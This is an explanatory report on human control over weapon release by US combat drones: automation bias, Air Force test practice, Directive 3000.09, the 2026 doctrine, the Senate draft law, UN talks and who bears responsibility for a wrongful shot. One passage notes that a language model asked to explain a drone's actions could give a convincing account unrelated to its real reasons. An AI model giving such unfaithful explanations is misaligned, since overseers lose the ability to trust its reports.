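All these experiments begin when the advice appears. By then the software may already have made an important choice, because it selects which tracks the operator sees. A January 2026 article in War on the Rocks calls this the "triage trap". In ordinary automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends, whereas in the triage trap the system has narrowed the options before the commander knows there was a choice. A pilot who sees one request to fire can refuse it, but can't compare it with three other aircraft that the software left off the screen.

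According to the article, institutions are more to blame than software, because commanders decide whether to reward speed or careful judgement. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about Lavender, an Israeli system that suggested people to target in Gaza. They think early reports that operators had only seconds to judge each suggestion were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. An operator who applies that level is not showing automation bias, even if it is set too low.

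Approving each shot also does little to limit the number of attacks. Shereshevsky compares a human team that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that finds 50 a day. Armed forces have often left lawful targets alone because they could not find and attack them all, and he argues that software removes this restraint even if people approve every strike properly. The argument is theoretical, and it concerns ground targets, which are far more numerous than enemy aircraft. For CCAs, a limit on the number of missiles carried would partly replace the lost restraint.

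### Training, displays and mission limits

Kahn and colleagues are fairly optimistic about training. The cadets, who had learned about AI and about decisions in combat, knew more about AI than the civilians and followed wrong advice less than half as often. They also showed the sort of judgement an operator needs when software is updated, switching almost twice as often when the adviser had been "extensively" tested as when it was still in testing. The young civilians barely distinguished between the two.

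But the study did not randomly assign the cadets to their training. They had volunteered for the survey, they were better at the task from the start (77% correct in practice, against 52%), and they took the test three years after the civilians. The effect remained after adjusting for practice scores, so skill at recognising the aircraft probably doesn't explain all of it, but selection might. The study is good evidence that some future officers resist bad advice, but weaker evidence that a course would make others do so.

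A short course may not be enough training. Anduril's chief engineer for the international version of its aircraft told the 2026 forum that the company had trained maintainers and operators within a week. Jensen wants the CCA's tablet to be as easy to use as a smartphone, without a manual. Easy controls give operators more time for judgement, but they don't teach them when the software tends to fail. If Horowitz and Kahn are right about overconfidence, people with a little experience are the most likely to defer to the software.

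The Israeli experiments give some support for better displays. More detailed information about a target made participants more willing to accept the AI's recommendations and removed the gap between the human and AI sources. That helps only when the recommendations are good. Kahn and colleagues cite research that simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The designs that worked best made users check the machine's answer for themselves.

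For a request to fire, such a display might show the label only after the raw evidence: the target's speed and height, whether it answered an IFF signal, which sensors agree, and how old the data is. The operator could then form a view before seeing the software's. This would take longer than reading a red symbol, so it suits the single request in the first timeline much better than the queue of four.

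Narrow mission limits help in a more mechanical way, by leaving fewer wrong aircraft for the software to propose. If it mistakes each friendly or civil aircraft for an enemy 1% of the time:

- Zone with 20 such aircraft = 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 false requests on average
- Zone with 2 such aircraft = 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 false requests on average

The smaller zone also produces fewer requests, which shortens the queue. None of these experiments tested mission limits, but the benefit of such limits depends on planners knowing where friendly aircraft will be, not on the operator's psychology. The limits also prevent the force from attacking any enemy that stays outside the zone. All three remedies would have helped the crews in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, especially more time and a second source.

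### Asking permission in Air Force tests

Major Trent McMullen, an F-15 pilot who leads a test division at Eglin, told the 2026 forum that his team makes the software request permission before taking a simulated shot. The rule applies to every kind of program the team flies, from those that follow written instructions to those trained by trial and error. Edwards Air Force Base describes a flight in which neural networks of the second kind flew a real XQ-58A against simulated opponents with simulated weapons.

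Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Borger of Air Combat Command said that in service, software can help find threats and recommend attacks, while operators should confirm that the target is hostile and authorise the weapon's release. This puts the operator in the loop for identification as well as release, provided that the operator has evidence besides the software's label to confirm that the target is hostile.

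If early tests include the request to fire, engineers can see how well the software flies while it waits for an answer, and pilots can find out how these requests interrupt their other work.

The forum account omits the number of requests, the pilots' response times and how often they refused. Without those figures, the practice shows that the software waits for an answer, but not that pilots judge the requests well. Testers could measure this by mixing in requests that should be refused, without warning the pilots, and counting how many they refuse. They could then repeat the test with two drones, with four, and with a degraded link.

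McMullen also wants to question the software after a mission, the way instructors question a pilot. Jensen would similarly like a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) to explain what the drone did at a given moment and why. Such a model can produce a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with why the drone acted, so testers would have to compare its explanations with the drone's recorded data.

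## The rules on human judgment, from 2012 to November 2026

The US Air Force has promised that a human will decide every weapon release by a CCA, which is stricter than American policy requires. Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, does not require a person to approve each shot, and it does not ban any type of autonomous weapon. The department issued it in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. President Trump ordered another revision in June 2026, but no new text had appeared by early December, so the 2023 edition apparently still applies.

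### How the directive classifies weapons

The current edition, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines three classes of weapon:

- An **autonomous weapon system** can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, once somebody has activated it.
- An **operator-supervised autonomous weapon system** is an autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage.
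- A **semi-autonomous weapon system** is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected.

A weapon is classed as semi-autonomous as long as an operator decides what to attack, even if its software chooses when to fire. The software may also find, track and identify possible targets and point them out to the operator.

An operator may select several aircraft at once if they form a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. A model of aircraft does not count as such a group. An operator can therefore order a semi-autonomous weapon to attack four particular fighters, but needs an autonomous weapon to attack any fighter of a given type.

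A drone that attacks a single track its operator picked is acting as a semi-autonomous weapon, even if software times the launch. The YFQ-44A's shot in July 2026 fits this description.

If the drone instead picks its own targets and fires unless the operator vetoes the shot, it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, provided the operator can use the veto. In a close fight that lasts six seconds, the operator could not react in time, so the drone probably would not count as supervised.

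A drone permitted to attack any hostile aircraft in a zone for the next twenty minutes is also an autonomous weapon, because software selects the targets.

A self-guiding missile, such as the AIM-120, counts as semi-autonomous if its users' tactics make it likely that its seeker will find only the selected target. This can fail, as it did in 2003 when a Patriot missile's seeker found Lieutenant White's F/A-18, which nobody had meant to attack, and the missile hit it.

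### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central requirement is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Neither edition defines "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, objects that it is unclear what level is enough and who decides.

Even officers have misunderstood the requirement. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise the engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls this "simply wrong".

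Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, agrees that there is no such rule. Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the department deliberately left out the words "human in the loop". He takes appropriate judgment to mean an informed human decision before the use of force, and a commander can make that decision before the drone takes off. In his example of Phalanx, the Navy's automatic gun, people exercise judgment when a commander authorises the gun's use and an operator switches it to automatic mode.

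That example shows why the standard is flexible, but also how little it can require of the person. Before a Patriot launch in 2003, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", but by Hawley's account he did not realise that he was approving a shot. Horowitz's word "informed" would exclude such a case, but the directive does not state how much the person must know.

The standard requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and an area that match what its commander and operator intended. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, concludes that the department therefore cannot field autonomous weapons without limits on time and geography. He led the group that drafted the 2012 edition, which limited only the time. The displays must also make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform.

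Other changes in 2023 weakened the text. In 2012 the department required testing to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, but it now requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that they will. Scharre calls this a softer requirement. It may also be more realistic, since no test can guarantee how software will behave against an enemy who is trying to fool it.

Human Rights Watch also fears that the new definition of an "unintended engagement" covers attacks on the wrong target but not other unintended harm. This criticism is less persuasive because the definition still includes unacceptable collateral damage.

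### Senior review and its exemptions

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before entering service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The officials check, among other things, whether the design allows for human judgment, how it accounts for the risk to anything that is not a target, and whether lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

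Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend crewed vehicles or bases against sudden or massed attacks
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles
- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to equipment

The two exemptions for supervised weapons apply only to attacks on "materiel", meaning equipment and not people. Scharre counts aircraft as materiel, although a fighter may have a pilot inside.

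This is how the rules would apply to a combat drone with lethal weapons:

| Order to the drone | Class of weapon | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack one aircraft that the operator has picked | Semi-autonomous | No, if the drone has no autonomous mode |
| Attack a particular flight of four enemy aircraft | Semi-autonomous | No, if the drone has no autonomous mode |
| Attack any hostile aircraft in a zone for 20 minutes, unless the operator vetoes the shot | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
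| Shoot down missiles in a sudden attack on a nearby crewed fighter, unless the operator vetoes the shot | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| Attack any enemy bomber in a zone, with no operator able to step in | Autonomous | Yes |

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is new and could greatly affect CCAs. Scharre points out that it lacks the condition about sudden or massed attacks. Read literally, it would let one drone protect another by firing at enemy aircraft without senior review, subject only to a human veto. The scope of "defending" is unclear, since an enemy fighter 60 kilometres away might already threaten a drone. The danger of waiting is also a weak justification for the exemption, because no crew dies if the drone holds fire too long.

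Outside these exemptions, the Air Force would need a new review to switch a CCA from attacking only if an operator approves to attacking unless an operator vetoes it, because the change would turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one. The directive also forbids commanders in the field to make such a change without authorization.

The deputy secretary of defense can, however, waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 edition did not allow the legal part of the review to be waived. The 2023 edition drops that restriction, though it separately requires each service to have its lawyers review every weapon it acquires or modifies.

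Outsiders have little evidence of how strict the reviewers are. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review. When the question came up again in January 2023, an official declined to comment on individual weapons.

### What the directive requires when the link fails

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) contained a rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft and other uncrewed vehicles. If the communications link degraded or failed, these weapons were allowed to attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. The 2023 edition omits this rule.

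The omission probably changes less than it seems to. A drone designed to choose new targets after losing contact has an autonomous mode, so the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons does not cover it. The exemptions for supervised weapons would not easily cover it either, because nobody can supervise it without a link. It would therefore need senior review, as it would have under the 2012 edition.

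The 2023 edition keeps a more general rule. If a weapon can't complete an attack within its limits, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. Suppose that an operator permits an attack on one aircraft for 60 seconds and the link fails after 20:

- Time left in which the drone may fire = 60 − 20 = 40 seconds

If the target leaves the permitted area or the 40 seconds run out, the drone has to break off, because it can't get more time. The Air Force could set a stricter rule that cancels the permission as soon as contact is lost, but the directive does not require it.

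### The April doctrine and the June memorandum

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures American forces use to decide what to attack. It did not announce the change, but Bloomberg News obtained the document and described it in June, in a story that NDTV carried.

The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a person starts each action. A new chapter on the future predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that the speed of war and the progress of America's adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

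Monitoring an action that software has started is human-on-the-loop control, but "actions" could mean pointing a sensor, proposing a target or launching a missile. CCA operators already monitor software that starts its own turns and searches, so the sentence would be a major change only if it covered target selection or weapon release. The reference to "completely autonomous systems" suggests that including these was at least considered.

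The same document warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official's statement is compatible with the doctrine because it describes the present, while the chapter concerns the future. It is harder to reconcile with Phalanx, which has selected its own targets since 1980, unless "AI" excludes such older software.

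The presidential memorandum could have more practical effect because it gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons. Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported the order on 8 June, which puts the deadline in early September. Three months after that, it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had missed the deadline or had finished the update without releasing it.

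Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to speed up the use of drones and robots across the services. Officials want it to begin operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command would have to follow whatever rules on target selection the revised directive contains.

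### The Senate's draft law

Congress may set its own conditions. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would put the directive's review process and its standard of human judgment into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the main requirements. Autonomous weapons would need:

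- supervision by human operators, with enough data for them to monitor the weapon
- a way to intervene or end an attack
- fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- records of the data and logic behind target selection

The Pentagon would also have to keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

These requirements would make "appropriate" more precise, but supervision and a means of ending an attack give a person only a veto, so the draft would still let a drone fire without human approval. The committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology, and it accepted most of the text of a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Support from both parties suggests that few senators on the committee wanted to require approval of every shot.

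If the text were applied to CCAs, a strict reading of "manual control" might require changes to the YFQ-44A, which Anduril did not design for remote piloting. The aircraft may already comply if an order to fly a set heading or return to base counts as manual control. The drafters would also have to decide whether a drone that has lost its link must hold fire, since it cannot receive an order to stop.

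Enforcement would depend partly on the Pentagon's independent testing office, which would check whether the weapons work as expected in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The bill had not become law by early December. In mid-November the House and Senate still had to agree on a common text and pass it, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Disputes over defence spending and Iran made the timing uncertain, and the Democrats were about to take control of both chambers.

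### The dispute over approving every shot

Anthropic, an AI company that supplies the Pentagon's classified networks, wants people to make the final decision to use force. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the technology is not yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons", according to NDTV, and the disagreement damaged the company's relations with the Pentagon. The Air Force has also promised that people will make the final decision to use force with CCAs.

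Approval takes little time when a single drone requests it at long range, but the delay matters more when several drones request it at once or the fight is at close range. A veto helps in a massed attack because the drones can keep firing while the operator concentrates on the doubtful cases, but in a close fight it often comes too late.

A veto does not solve the problem of jamming, because it also needs a working link. Jamming is therefore an argument for drones that fire with nobody in or on the loop, although people often cite it, along with speed, as a reason for supervised firing.

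Horowitz expects the US military to need autonomous weapons for a war in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, and thinks the war in Ukraine has shown how electronic warfare disrupts remotely piloted drones. He imagines a commander sending a second generation of CCAs into a war zone to attack enemy bombers. The drones would fire once they had identified a bomber, without further human approval.

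Defenders of approval have a partial answer to this. Before a drone loses contact, an operator could select a particular flight of bombers and authorize the drone to attack them for a limited time, and it would still be a semi-autonomous weapon. This does not help against bombers that nobody has found yet, so the two sides disagree about targets that appear after the link has failed. Holding fire may let the bombers through, but firing means attacking a target that nobody has checked.

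The answer depends on how well software can identify aircraft. Horowitz points out that testing would first have to show that such drones are accurate. He also thinks that autonomous weapons suit "cleaner" battlefields, and that ships and aircraft are easier to target accurately than individual people. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, voiced similar trust in the software after his 2024 flight in the X-62A.

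That confidence is easier to justify over empty ocean than over Iraq in 2003, where coalition aircraft flew thousands of sorties for every enemy missile. But the ocean may not stay empty, and the crew of the *Vincennes* was fighting speedboats at sea when it mistook an airliner for a fighter. The CCA missile shots of 2026 did not test for this kind of error. The case for letting drones fire without approval will be weak until testers have measured how often the software picks the wrong aircraft in crowded airspace, with jamming and false signals.

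### The UN talks and the case for a treaty

Opponents of autonomous weapons do not want to leave the decision to each country's testers. Countries have discussed limits for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without an agreement to negotiate a binding treaty.

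The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument". The group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, according to Anews. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted one by the end of 2026.

About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press's summary of a Reuters report. The convention works by consensus, so any one of the three could have blocked the plan and could block a binding text in 2028. The General Assembly doesn't need consensus, and in October, 163 states in one of its committees had backed a resolution calling for negotiations. A treaty could move faster there, but it would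 not bind states that refused to join.

The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the result. It wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the others. The Stop Killer Robots campaign called the agreement weakened. Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the campaign, wants to ban autonomous weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without "meaningful human control" or that target people, and to require such control over the rest.

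These proposals might not require a person to approve every shot by a combat drone. CCAs attack aircraft, so a ban on weapons that directly target people might not cover them. Human Rights Watch also accepts that an exception for defending bases and ships against sudden attacks may be legitimate. A CCA that waited for an operator's informed approval would probably meet the group's standard. If the operator had only a veto, compliance would depend on how the treaty defined meaningful control.

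American officials dislike the phrase "meaningful human control". Horowitz argues that it implies more supervision than many ordinary guided weapons allow, since operators cannot call back some missiles after launch. Human Rights Watch replies that "control" is the right word because it covers both a person's judgment and the physical act of stopping the weapon. Horowitz's objection is strong if control must last until impact, but much weaker if a person can exercise control by choosing a particular target shortly before launch, as the pilot who fires an AIM-120 does.

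DiNapoli and Horowitz would both stop using "loop" terms, but DiNapoli would replace them with "meaningful human control" and Horowitz with "human judgment". The choice affects what designers must build, because a commander can exercise judgment before take-off and have no further contact with the drone, whereas control suggests that somebody can still intervene in what it does.

Compliance would be hard to verify under either wording, because an inspector could not tell from outside whether an aircraft requires approval or allows only a veto. Records of target selection like those in the Senate draft would help a government show that its forces had complied, but a rival that had broken the rules would have little reason to share its records.

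### Who is responsible for a wrongful shot

If a CCA shoots down an airliner that its software labelled hostile, the state that operates the drone is internationally responsible for what its armed forces did, whether a pilot, an operator or a computer released the missile. Responsibility within that state is harder to assign, because the people involved made different decisions.

Directive 3000.09 requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to use appropriate care and follow the law of war. Software has no legal duties. The April doctrine makes commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their area, and for obeying the law of war. But war crimes generally require intent or at least recklessness, so an honest and reasonable error would usually lead to discipline or compensation, if anything.

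In a remotely piloted attack, the crew identifies the target and fires, so investigators would start with what the crew saw and whether the shot was reasonable. They would also investigate the person who cleared the attack. If the crew hit the coordinates headquarters gave it, but those coordinates were wrong, most of the blame would fall on headquarters.

When an operator approves each shot, the operator is responsible for accepting the software's proposal. How much they should be blamed depends on what they could have known. An operator who ignored a valid reply from the airliner's transponder made a serious error, while one who saw only a red symbol and had ten seconds to decide had little chance to do better. In the second case, the directive supports looking for fault higher in the chain of command, because it requires the services to train operators and give them displays they can understand.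 A commander who assigned too many drones to one person would share the blame.

If the operator can only veto a shot, the operator's fault would be a failure to act, which is difficult to prove. Investigators would have to show that the operator noticed the mistake, or should have, in time to stop the shot. After the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003, the American authorities disagreed about whether to punish an officer for such a failure. The commander who chose the veto mode would be more responsible than under an approval rule, because that choice let the drone fire if the operator didn't respond.

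In Horowitz's example of the bombers, where humans give only mission orders, the commander who authorised the mission is accountable for the use of force. That commander never saw the airliner, but can be held responsible for sending the drone into airspace with civil traffic or for ignoring known weaknesses in the software. If the tests were sound, the area seemed empty and the software still made a rare error, everyone may have acted reasonably, in which case no individual would be to blame.

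Supporters of a treaty say this gap is a reason to require human control. A defender of autonomous weapons could reply that ordinary missiles also go astray without anyone being at fault, but software may repeat the same mistake on every aircraft that carries it. The senior officials who approved the weapon should therefore answer for the error rate they accepted, even if the commander isn't guilty of the particular shot.

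Mission planners and developers can be at fault under any of these arrangements, and their share of the responsibility grows as software takes over more of the decision. A planner might have left an air route out of the drone's no-fire zones. A developer might have trained the software on too few civil aircraft, or hidden a weakness that testing had revealed. If the developer disclosed the weakness and the Air Force bought the drone anyway, the Air Force bears more of the responsibility.

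Investigators can tell these faults apart only if they can reconstruct what the software detected, what it showed the operator and when the operator responded. The broken data recorders in the F/A-18 case made this harder. The Senate's proposed records would include the data and logic behind each target selection, but investigators would also need a recording of the operator's screen to judge whether the approval was reasonable.
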